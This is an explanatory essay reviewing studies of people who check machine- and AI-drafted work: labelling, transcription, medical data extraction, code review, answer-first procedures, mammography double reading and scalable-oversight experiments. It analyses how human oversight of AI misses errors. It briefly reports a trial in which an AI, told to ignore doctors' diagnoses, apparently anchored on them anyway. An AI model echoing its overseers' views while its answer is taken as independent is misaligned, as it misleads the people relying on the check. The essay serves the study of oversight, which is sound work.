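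| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers score almost the same on labels that a person drafted, but each scores clearly higher than the other on labels that it drafted itself. Someone choosing between them would therefore pick whichever parser had drafted the test labels.

Some of the difference between the first row and the other two may instead be due to the number of people involved. Two people worked on the human labels, one writing them and one correcting them, while only one worked on each parser's output. But that can't explain why each parser did best on its own corrected output, because the two outputs each had one reviewer.

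The scores also give a rough upper limit for the detection rate. If the human labels were all correct, Turbo got 17.7% of words wrong. Its reviewers changed its answer on 10.8% of words, so even if every change corrected an error, they caught only 61% of the errors.

The human labels weren't all correct. The fifth student ranked the competing labels for each sentence without knowing where they came from. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the parsers gave, the student preferred the human label in 74 to 85% of cases. When both parsers had given the approved answer, that fell to 52 to 58%. The parsers' higher scores were therefore partly justified, because some of their shared answers were right where the human labels were wrong. But most of the credit a parser got for approved answers that only it gave was unjustified.

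Reviewers can agree with each other and still miss errors. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study of part-of-speech tagging by Marcus and colleagues, in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags. Marcus and colleagues concluded that correcting gave more consistent and better labels, but these figures would also count two annotators as agreeing when both left the same wrong tag alone.

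### How a draft label becomes the answer key

The earlier invented example, in which a model got 100 of 1,000 labels wrong, also shows how approved errors end up in a model's score. This time, for simplicity, we assume reviewers never change a right label to a wrong one.

1. Reviewers correct 60 of the errors and approve the other 40.
2. The team saves the result as the reference labels, often called ground truth. Unless somebody also saves the drafts, there is no record of which labels came from the model.
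3. The team tests the same model against these labels. Its true accuracy is 90%, but it differs from the reference only on the 60 labels that reviewers changed, so it scores 94%.

The less the reviewers catch, the better the model's score. If they approved everything, it would get 100%. In the terms of the earlier formula, the model's measured error rate is

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

which is roughly the share of its drafts that reviewers changed. A manager who judged Swedish coders by how often verifiers changed their codes would have made the same mistake.

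This puts other models at a disadvantage. Suppose a better model gets only 50 of the 1,000 items wrong, all on items the first model got right. Its true accuracy is 95%. But the test also counts its correct answers on the 40 mislabeled items as errors, so it scores 91% and ranks below the worse model. If the team trains its next system on the same labels, that system will also score higher for repeating the 40 mistakes.

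Having several people review each label and taking a majority vote removes mistakes that reviewers make separately, but it helps much less when they have all seen the same suggestion.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested majority votes with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, choosing from 20 labels. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted.

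The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 81 and 87% with them. The note about AI made little difference. Unanimous support for GPT-4's labels rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with the highlighted ones. People also took longer with suggestions, at between 66 and 79 seconds per quote compared with about 54 without them, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

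The researchers then used the labels to grade GPT-4, as a team might with any reviewed labels. They calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama 3.1, tested in the same way, scored 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons.

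This experiment has the unaided control group that Biro's lacks, but none of its suggestions were known to be wrong. Many of the labels are a matter of interpretation, and the workers often disagreed with each other even without suggestions. So the experiment shows that the suggestions changed people's answers, but not that they made them worse. GPT-4 may have pointed out labels the workers had overlooked. Today's models are much better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 used in this study, so their suggestions might improve the labels more often. Even then, 0.79 would be a bad measure of how well the model agrees with people, because those people had seen its answers first.

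The change also affected what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. In the control group, the majority found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Among people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, the majority found 19. A health department would conclude from the first set of labels that data hardly mattered to people, and from the second that it mattered as much as wanting to get back to normal.

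## When does a draft improve the final result?

A reviewer who approves a machine's draft labels too readily may still produce better labels than someone who starts from scratch, because people working alone also make mistakes. Correcting a draft is also usually faster than starting from scratch, and a team can use the time saved to label more items or add a second check.

### The break-even point

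Call the error rate of someone starting afresh *h*. By the outgoing-error formula from the first section, a draft improves the result when

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *h*

A draft can improve the final result even when reviewers miss half of its errors. Suppose a machine reads 1,000 printed records and gets 40 wrong. Reviewers correct half of these errors and introduce no new ones, so 20 remain. If people typing the same records from scratch get 30 wrong, the reviewed draft has a third fewer errors.

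If there are no false corrections, the condition simplifies to *d* > 1 − *h*/*e*. In this example, reviewers need to catch only a little over 25% of the errors for the draft to be worth using. If the machine is more accurate than a person, they don't need to catch any.

False corrections can quickly erase the advantage of drafts, because most drafts are right. If reviewers introduce errors into just 1% of the right records, they add almost 10 errors, which brings the total to 29.6, barely fewer than with typing.

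Now the office moves on to faded handwriting. The machine gets 12% wrong and people typing from scratch get 5% wrong. Reviewers still catch half of the machine's errors, but that leaves 60 in 1,000 records, against 50 from scratch. They would have to catch more than 58% for the draft to help. The difficulty of the task doesn't decide the matter by itself. If people's own error rate had also tripled, to 9%, the draft would still have won. It lost because the handwriting was a bigger problem for the machine than for the people. (Reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, since writing that is hard to read is hard to check.)

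In practice, people's error rate differs between the items the machine gets right and those it gets wrong. If people starting afresh get a share *u* of the machine's failures wrong and a share *v* of its successes wrong, the condition becomes

*e*(1 − *d* − *u*) < (1 − *e*)(*v* − *f*)

The left side is the harm the draft does when it is wrong, and the right side is the help it gives when it is right. In the invented labelling example from the first section, the draft raised people's error rate from 25% to 40% on the labels the machine got wrong and lowered it from 8% to 2% on the rest. The two effects balance when the machine gets 6/21, or about 29%, of the labels wrong.

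### Fewer errors, but in the wrong place

In the printed records example, the draft cut the errors from 30 to 20. If 50 of the 1,000 people belong to a small immigrant community whose names the machine often misreads, all 20 remaining errors could be among them. Typists working from scratch would have got only one or two of those 50 names wrong. The draft would then have raised overall accuracy from 97% to 98% but lowered accuracy for this community from about 97% to 60%.

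Scattered mistakes are also easier to deal with. They partly cancel out in totals, as the miscoded miners and stone-cutters did, and a second typist is unlikely to make the same ones. The machine's misreadings are all errors in the same direction and will recur in the next batch.

The break-even condition gives every error equal weight. In this example, the draft does more harm than good if each misread community name matters more than 1.5 times as much as an ordinary error. To check whether a draft helps when some errors matter more than others, a team has to break its error rate down by type of item.

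### Two experiments on grammar, with opposite results

Berzak and colleagues report that students who corrected parsers' output produced worse labels than people who labeled from scratch. When the two versions differed, a judge preferred the from-scratch one in 57 to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found no such loss. Four annotators labelled Czech newspaper text, sometimes correcting a parser's draft and sometimes labelling from scratch, and nobody labelled the same text twice. Their accuracy was 94.5% with the draft and 94.3% without it, which is no real difference. A word counted as correct only if its full label was correct. With the draft, the annotators also worked faster and agreed with each other more.

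The quality of the drafts probably explains much of the disagreement. The Czech parser got about 91% of words right on text similar to its training data. Berzak's parsers got about 82% right on essays by learners of English, which were unlike their training data. Even with the better parser, final accuracy was about the same with drafts as without them. Annotators working from scratch got 5.7% of labels wrong, while the parser's drafts had 9.1% wrong. Annotators correcting the drafts had to remove a net 37% of the parser's errors to match the from-scratch result, and they removed about 39%.

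Other aids affected accuracy more than the draft did. Some annotators had automatic checks for impossible combinations of labels and could see an existing analysis of the sentence's meaning. With both aids, accuracy rose to 96.4% with a draft and 96.6% without one, which was higher than with a draft alone.

### How accurate must speech recognition be?

Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people have to be fast and accurate. In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) measured when correcting a machine's transcript takes longer than typing a new one. They set a speech recogniser to produce transcripts of TED talks at varying levels of quality, so the mistakes were ones the software made itself. In the larger of two studies, 160 online workers transcribed the talks.

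Correcting a machine-drafted transcript was faster than typing one from scratch only when the draft's word error rate was below about 30%. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Above 30%, people spent more time listening, comparing and fixing errors than typing would have taken.

The workers were slow to notice when a draft was no longer saving them time. They kept correcting transcripts with error rates between 30 and 45%, although typing from scratch would have been quicker. The time they took started to fall again only above about 45%, because more people deleted large chunks and retyped them. Above 50%, about 43% of workers cleared the text, compared with 7% when the error rate was under 30%. In the second study, in which 16 people each saw transcripts of different quality, those who had seen good drafts were less willing to give up on bad ones.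 It would therefore be better for the software, not the reviewer, to decide when to withhold a draft.

The 30% threshold concerns time, but a fast transcript can still be wrong. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues measured both time and accuracy in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*. Nine people used four different interfaces to transcribe 461 short segments of TED talks where the speech recogniser's confidence was low.

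| Method | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 17.6% |
| Typing from scratch | 21.2% |
| Correcting the draft | 13.1% |
| Correcting, with doubtful words in red | 13.4% |
| Retyping everything with the draft in view | 14.4% |

Transcribers who corrected the machine's draft reduced its error rate by only about a quarter, but the result was still far better than typing from scratch and took about half the time. This supports draft-first review, because the draft helped even though reviewers left most of its errors in place. The gain varied between transcribers. The poor results from typing from scratch came mostly from the least skilled, but the draft also helped several of the best.

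People missed more errors when the draft contained more of them. Once the machine got more than roughly 20 to 30% of the words wrong, retyping with the draft in view gave better results than correcting it, presumably because retyping made them deal with every word. Colouring the doubtful words red had little effect, so the emoji that FromThePage puts in place of uncertain words may not help much either, although they do force the volunteer to type something.

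The two studies disagree about when typing from scratch is faster than correcting a draft. Sperber and colleagues found typing faster only when a correction meant changing more than about two-thirds of the words. Their segments were at most 15 words long, so people didn't have to search far for the mistakes, which may explain some of the difference. The exact threshold therefore depends on the screen and the length of the text as well as on the recogniser.

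### Drafting the data for medical reviews

A systematic review combines the results of many studies of a treatment, so someone first has to copy details such as patient numbers and outcomes out of every paper. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested the use of AI drafts for this job in six reviews that were already under way. A version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while other staff extracted the same data without AI. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced the data compared both sets with a reference standard, covering 9,341 items from 63 studies.

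| | AI draft, human check | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the relevant data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. This is good evidence for drafting because it comes from real work and includes a comparison with unaided people, which many of the medical experiments lacked. The advantage of two percentage points is modest, equal to about 187 fewer wrong items in the whole set, and the difference in major errors is small enough to be chance. The researchers also had trouble tracking time consistently, and classifying the errors took some subjective judgement.

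The published figures don't include how often Claude was wrong before the human check, so we can't calculate what share of its errors people caught. Both methods most often failed by leaving something out. To find an omission, the checker has to search the paper for what the draft lacks, as Eckman's listers had to search for missing houses. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all far behind current ones, so today's drafts should be better, but the checking may not be.

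### Better than a person, but worse than the machine

Across many tasks, AI help improves people's work on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better in that experiment, the person alone or the AI alone.

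These comparisons answer different questions. The first bears on whether to give a reviewer the draft, and the second on whether to have a reviewer at all if accuracy is the only goal. Two tasks from one of the experiments show how far apart the answers can be:

| Share of right answers | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
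| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI's answers cut people's error rate from 45% to 31%. But the AI alone was wrong only 27% of the time, so people must have overruled more of its right answers than they corrected wrong ones. On the birds, the AI alone was wrong 27% of the time and people alone 19%, but people who saw the AI's answers were wrong only 10% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. The pooled results fit this idea. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

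The type of task mattered as well. When people chose between fixed options, the person and the AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 above. The second figure rests on only 34 comparisons and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is too large to be chance. This may be because a person creating something can leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments, as in most review, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between their answers.

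Recchia and colleagues point out that the loss disappears if one counts only the experiments from 2022 and 2023. A later update found a loss again, which is evidence against the idea that newer AI is easier to work with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Small experiments tended to report larger benefits, so the 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

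In the newer data, AI alone was clearly better than people at making decisions, while the two were closer in performance at creating things. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked its own samples. That agent found no wrong averages or sample sizes, but different models can make the same mistake, and the researchers call for larger independent audits.

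The second comparison is not decisive for oversight, because an organisation may need a person to approve an AI's work for legal or safety reasons even if that person lowers the average score. It then matters which errors the person catches, and an average across hundreds of experiments does not show this.

### Twice as much code, and no larger share reverted

Software companies rarely know the error rate of the code they approve, so they look at what happens afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each developer got accepted. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and AI had written about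 90% of them.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, as automated reviewers took over much of the work. The number of pull requests per developer that reverted, or undid, an earlier change grew an estimated 1.4-fold. But total output grew faster, so the share of pull requests that were reversals fell slightly.

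This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a change breaks a service within hours, someone will probably revert it, and a flood of such changes would have shown up in the figures. It is much weaker evidence about the errors that reviewers missed. A reversal happens only if a faulty change gets through, somebody notices the fault, and they undo the change instead of patching it. Roughly,

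share reverted = outgoing error rate × share of faulty changes that someone finds and reverts

Suppose 3% of accepted changes are faulty and developers revert a third of those, or 1% of all accepted changes. If the faulty share doubles to 6% but developers revert only a sixth of the faulty changes, they still revert 1% of all accepted changes. This could easily happen, because people who have less time to read code before accepting it may also take longer to find its faults. If output has also doubled, the company has four times as many faulty changes.

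Security holes that nobody has exploited yet and code that works but is hard to maintain won't cause a reversal, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures miss such problems. They also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

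Bodkin and colleagues saw a similar decline in human attention in a larger dataset, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024. The rate fell even for changes with no trace of AI, so reviewers with more to read may be giving less attention to all code, including what their colleagues wrote by hand.

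## Does it help to answer before seeing the draft?

Reviewers who skim a finished draft might examine the material more closely if they had to give their own answer first. On the emissions screen, they would enter the 2020 figure from the table before seeing the AI's answer of 869, then choose which of the two to submit.

This leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI's answer could have any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses such records to sort disagreements between a person and an AI:

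| | Person keeps the first answer | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

When reviewers see the draft first, their approval doesn't show whether they agreed with it all along or gave in. Recording their own answer beforehand can help distinguish the two, but if that answer matches the AI's, it can't show how much they rely on the AI. In the procedure in *More Isn't Always Better*, people also rate their confidence before and after the advice, which can reveal that the advice made someone less confident even though they kept the same answer.

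Answering before seeing the draft takes more time. The transcribers of Kwak'wala, for instance, would have lost all the time they saved by using drafts if they had typed each page first. Reviewers may also anchor on their own first answer instead of the draft.

### Tests with deliberately wrong advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of holding back advice. They call these cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that interrupt quick decisions so that people think. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, click a button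 to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Holding back the advice undid a little under half of the harm that wrong suggestions caused. It didn't raise overall accuracy, though, so people must have done worse on the questions the AI got right. Judging from the figures, they answered roughly 67% of those correctly, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately.

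The three ways of holding back advice did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that recording an answer works better than a 30-second wait. One possible explanation is that people form a guess while they wait.

Participants found the interfaces that held back advice more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. More clearly, people who liked their interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A design that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but participants thought a "what if" design was more helpful. A team that picks the review screen its reviewers prefer could easily end up with one that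 does less to reduce overreliance.

To see who benefits, Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, holding back advice raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, an increase that could be due to chance. On the easier part of the task, picking the ingredient, both groups gained about equally. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment that tried three forcing designs on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the designs reduced the bias caused by the AI's recommendations.

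The best evidence for answering first is a trial published in September 2026. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading AI advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

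One group answered before seeing the advice, and another saw the advice before answering. Both then gave a final answer, so both groups answered the same number of times. Half of the advice was misleading.

| Share of final answers with the right plan and reason | Own answer first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |

When the advice was misleading, people who answered before seeing it did about as well as the third group, which had no AI. People who answered first copied the misleading plan and reason in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw the advice first.

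Whether answering first helps overall depends on how often the advice is wrong. Going by the table, it gains 16 points on misleading advice and loses 1 point on good advice, so it would help if more than about 6% of the advice was misleading. But the trial was too small to measure the loss precisely, and within the statistical uncertainty it could be as large as 12 points. In that case, answering first would help only if more than about 40% of the advice was misleading. A panel of experts decided which answers were right. The participants were students working through invented scenarios, so practising teachers might respond differently.

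### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output.

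The radiologists who answered first were less influenced by the AI than those who saw its output immediately. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the other group. Among the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the other group, a difference too small for a study of this size to establish. The AI alone was 94% accurate.

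After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists in the answer-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements. They revised about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. That was probably too few. Each finding was either present or absent, so in any disagreement exactly one side was right. The group's final judgements differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 4 points more accurate, which means that it was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. (The reference answers were majority votes among radiologists who often disagreed, so "right" is approximate here.)

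People who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This weakens one of the main arguments for the procedure, since recording a disagreement is useful only if it leads someone to look again. An organisation could avoid this problem by automatically sending disagreements to another person.

Answering first did not take longer on average, as both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image. Individual speeds varied so widely that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately may have considered it more carefully.

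### Doctors working with a stronger AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that whether doctors answered before or after seeing the AI's diagnoses made little difference to their overall score (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, preprint 2025, journal 2026). Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's diagnoses first. The others answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the system and received its opinion and a comparison of the two.

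Doctors who saw the AI's answer before giving their own scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's answer. The 3-point difference between the groups could be chance, because the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher.

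This is to be expected if the AI is better than the doctors, since moving towards its answers then usually helps. The AI alone averaged 87%. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how well either order protects against bad advice. It does show that second opinions can do harm. When doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer, their scores on the key decisions then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

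The AI in the trial also seems to have anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first gave their diagnoses to the AI, which was instructed to ignore them while making its own assessment. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 cases where the AI went first, this happened only 3% of the time, even though those doctors had seen the AI's list and could have copied from it. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would be misled. A simple fix is to have the model answer before it receives the reviewer's answer.

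In medicine, answering first may also help patients trust their doctors. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people reading about a consultation were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor had formed an independent view first. This is a reason to consider the procedure, but it isn't evidence that the diagnoses are better.

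### When the second reader can't see the first reading

Breast screening provides much larger comparisons, with people as both drafter and reviewer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. This resembles draft-first review when the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. Hiding that decision makes the review independent, which radiologists call blinded double reading.

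*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) summarises a Dutch study of about 87,000 mammograms by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015). The programme switched between the two methods every month and recalled a woman for further tests if either reader thought it necessary.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Second reader saw the first decision | Second reader did not |
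|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 28 | 33 |
| False alarms | 22 | 26 |
| Cancers found at screening | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Cancers that came to light before the next screening | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With blinding, the programme caught 83% of the cancers instead of 76%, but it also raised about four more false alarms for each extra cancer found. The difference in cancers found at screening could, on its own, be due to chance, but the difference in the share caught is unlikely to be.

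Blinding worked by producing more disagreements between readers. Disagreements accounted for 57% of recalls with blinding and 29% without it, so second readers who could see the first decision had probably been going along with it. These disagreements are valuable. *Screening-detected breast cancers* reports that independent readers in Norway disagreed on 5% of screenings, but those screenings included 24% of the cancers found.

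The benefit of blinded reading depends on how disagreements are settled. When a third radiologist retrospectively settled the Dutch disagreements, recalls under blinding fell by about a third, but the share of cancers caught fell back to 76% because the arbitrator dismissed cancers that one of the readers had spotted. Blinded reading still looked slightly better than unblinded reading with the same arbitration, which caught 73%.

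Cooper and colleagues studied 1.1 million women at 43 centres in England, all of which sent disagreements between readers to arbitration. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the first reader's decision was hidden from the second reader and 4.16% when it was visible, and found cancer at about the same rate. Among women attending their first screening whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also recalled 75% when the decision was visible and 70% when it was hidden. If the first reader had not recalled the woman, hiding the decision made no difference to the second reader's. Second readers therefore seem to have copied recalls but not all-clears, and a copied recall usually skipped arbitration, which might have overruled it.

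Blinding may not explain all of this difference. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier decision to copy. The centres that chose blinding may have had more experienced staff.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that among 99,013 Dutch women, the blinded second reader found 82 cancers that the first had missed but also caused 530 more false alarms. The southern Dutch region replaced unblinded with blinded reading in 2015, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, describes the current national procedure, in which one of the two radiologists looks again after a disagreement and may call in a third. Whether a machine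 could be one of the two readers is a separate question.

### Why the results differ

The gap in skill between the person and the machine explains much of the difference. Yan's trainees benefited from answering first because half of the advice was misleading. Everett's doctors had an AI that was better than they were, so protection from its errors helped them little. The veterinary radiologists had an AI that was somewhat better than they were, and the benefit of answering first when it was wrong roughly cancelled the harm when it was right.

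People also seem to revise more when they have to give a final answer after seeing the advice. Of the trainee teachers who started with a wrong answer and then saw good advice, at least a third switched to the right one. The radiologists revised only one in twenty of their disagreements. They had already judged 33 findings and could move on to the next image without changing any, while the trainees had to enter a final answer. Everett's doctors also had to state whether they were keeping or changing their answers, and they changed them often. The radiologists were far more experienced than the trainees, which could explain equally well why they revised less, but requiring a fresh final answer is an easy precaution.

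Free revision is also risky because people can give up right answers. After misleading advice, the trainees changed at least 16% of their correct first answers to wrong ones. A team that saves only the final answers can't see these changes.

Time pressure probably makes people give up their own answers more readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, final judgements moved towards the AI's predictions, and more so when time was short. People who were more confident in their initial judgement deferred less. A procedure that works for someone with three minutes per image may therefore help less when a reviewer has a queue to clear. That reviewer also has an incentive to type any first answer that will unlock the draft.

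### When the first answer would be a guess

The procedure assumes that the reviewer's own answer is worth something. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that the AI is right with probability *a*, the reviewer working alone is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

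If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 90%, the AI is right in only 68% of their disagreements, so each one deserves another look. If the reviewer is guessing and is right half the time, the AI is right in 95% of the disagreements, the same as its usual rate, so a disagreement is no evidence that the AI is wrong. The reviewer will usually be wrong if they stick with the guess, and will have wasted the effort of making it if they drop it.

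Recording a view first doesn't always protect people on hard questions. Recchia and colleagues found that people who gave a probability first still drifted towards a model's wrong answers.

Writing a full answer first is often impractical for long pieces of work, such as a program or a 60-page safety assessment. A reviewer could still write down a few expectations before opening the AI's draft, such as which files a code change should touch or which risks the assessment has to cover. The reviewer could then check the draft against this list for omissions, which are otherwise hard to notice. But the experiments on answering first had people answer short questions in full, so they provide little evidence of how well a partial list would work.

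## Can people judge answers from a model that knows more than they do?

In some of the hardest AI oversight work, reviewers can only guess at the right answer, so writing their own before they see the AI's is of little use. For example, a person with no medical training who has to approve an AI's surgical advice can't usefully compare it with their own answer. Researchers in scalable oversight study whether such a person can still tell good answers from bad ones.

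### Questions that experts can answer

Researchers can't score a reviewer's judgment when nobody knows the right answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results only at the end. For example, people without clinical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that was trained on both good research and outdated or debunked claims. If their method works, it may also work on questions that no expert can answer.

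Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used test questions with known answers instead of experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge, and the rest came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per story question, too little to read the story, but the model had the full text. All questions had four options, and participants could chat with the model however they liked.

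| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model clearly scored higher than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided. However, each column of results came from only four people. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group who scored above 80% unaided and so hardly counted as a non-expert. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody can do in real oversight.

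The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The participants believed cross-examining the model had helped. They asked it for single facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

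Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found reason to doubt this explanation. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This led Recchia and colleagues to suspect, as mentioned earlier, that people were answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

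The pattern alone doesn't prove this, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people either know an answer or pick one of the four options at random. To score 57% alone, they must know 43% of the answers. If they defer on the remaining 57% of questions, and the model gets 57% of those right, their total is

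43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 76%

The real participants scored 75%. The close match is partly luck. The model was probably weaker than usual on questions that people found hard, and good prompting could have made it stronger. Still, participants could have reached this score without catching any of the model's mistakes.

On the story questions, by contrast, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. People who hadn't read the story had little knowledge of their own to use, but they had the text, and many asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up.

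A reviewer who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest corrects an error only when they know the answer. If a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the reviewer knows the answers to 150 of those, together they get 75% right, compared with 60% for the model alone. If a later model gets only 50 wrong, all on specialist points the reviewer knows nothing about, together they get 95% right, but the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches falls from 38% to zero.

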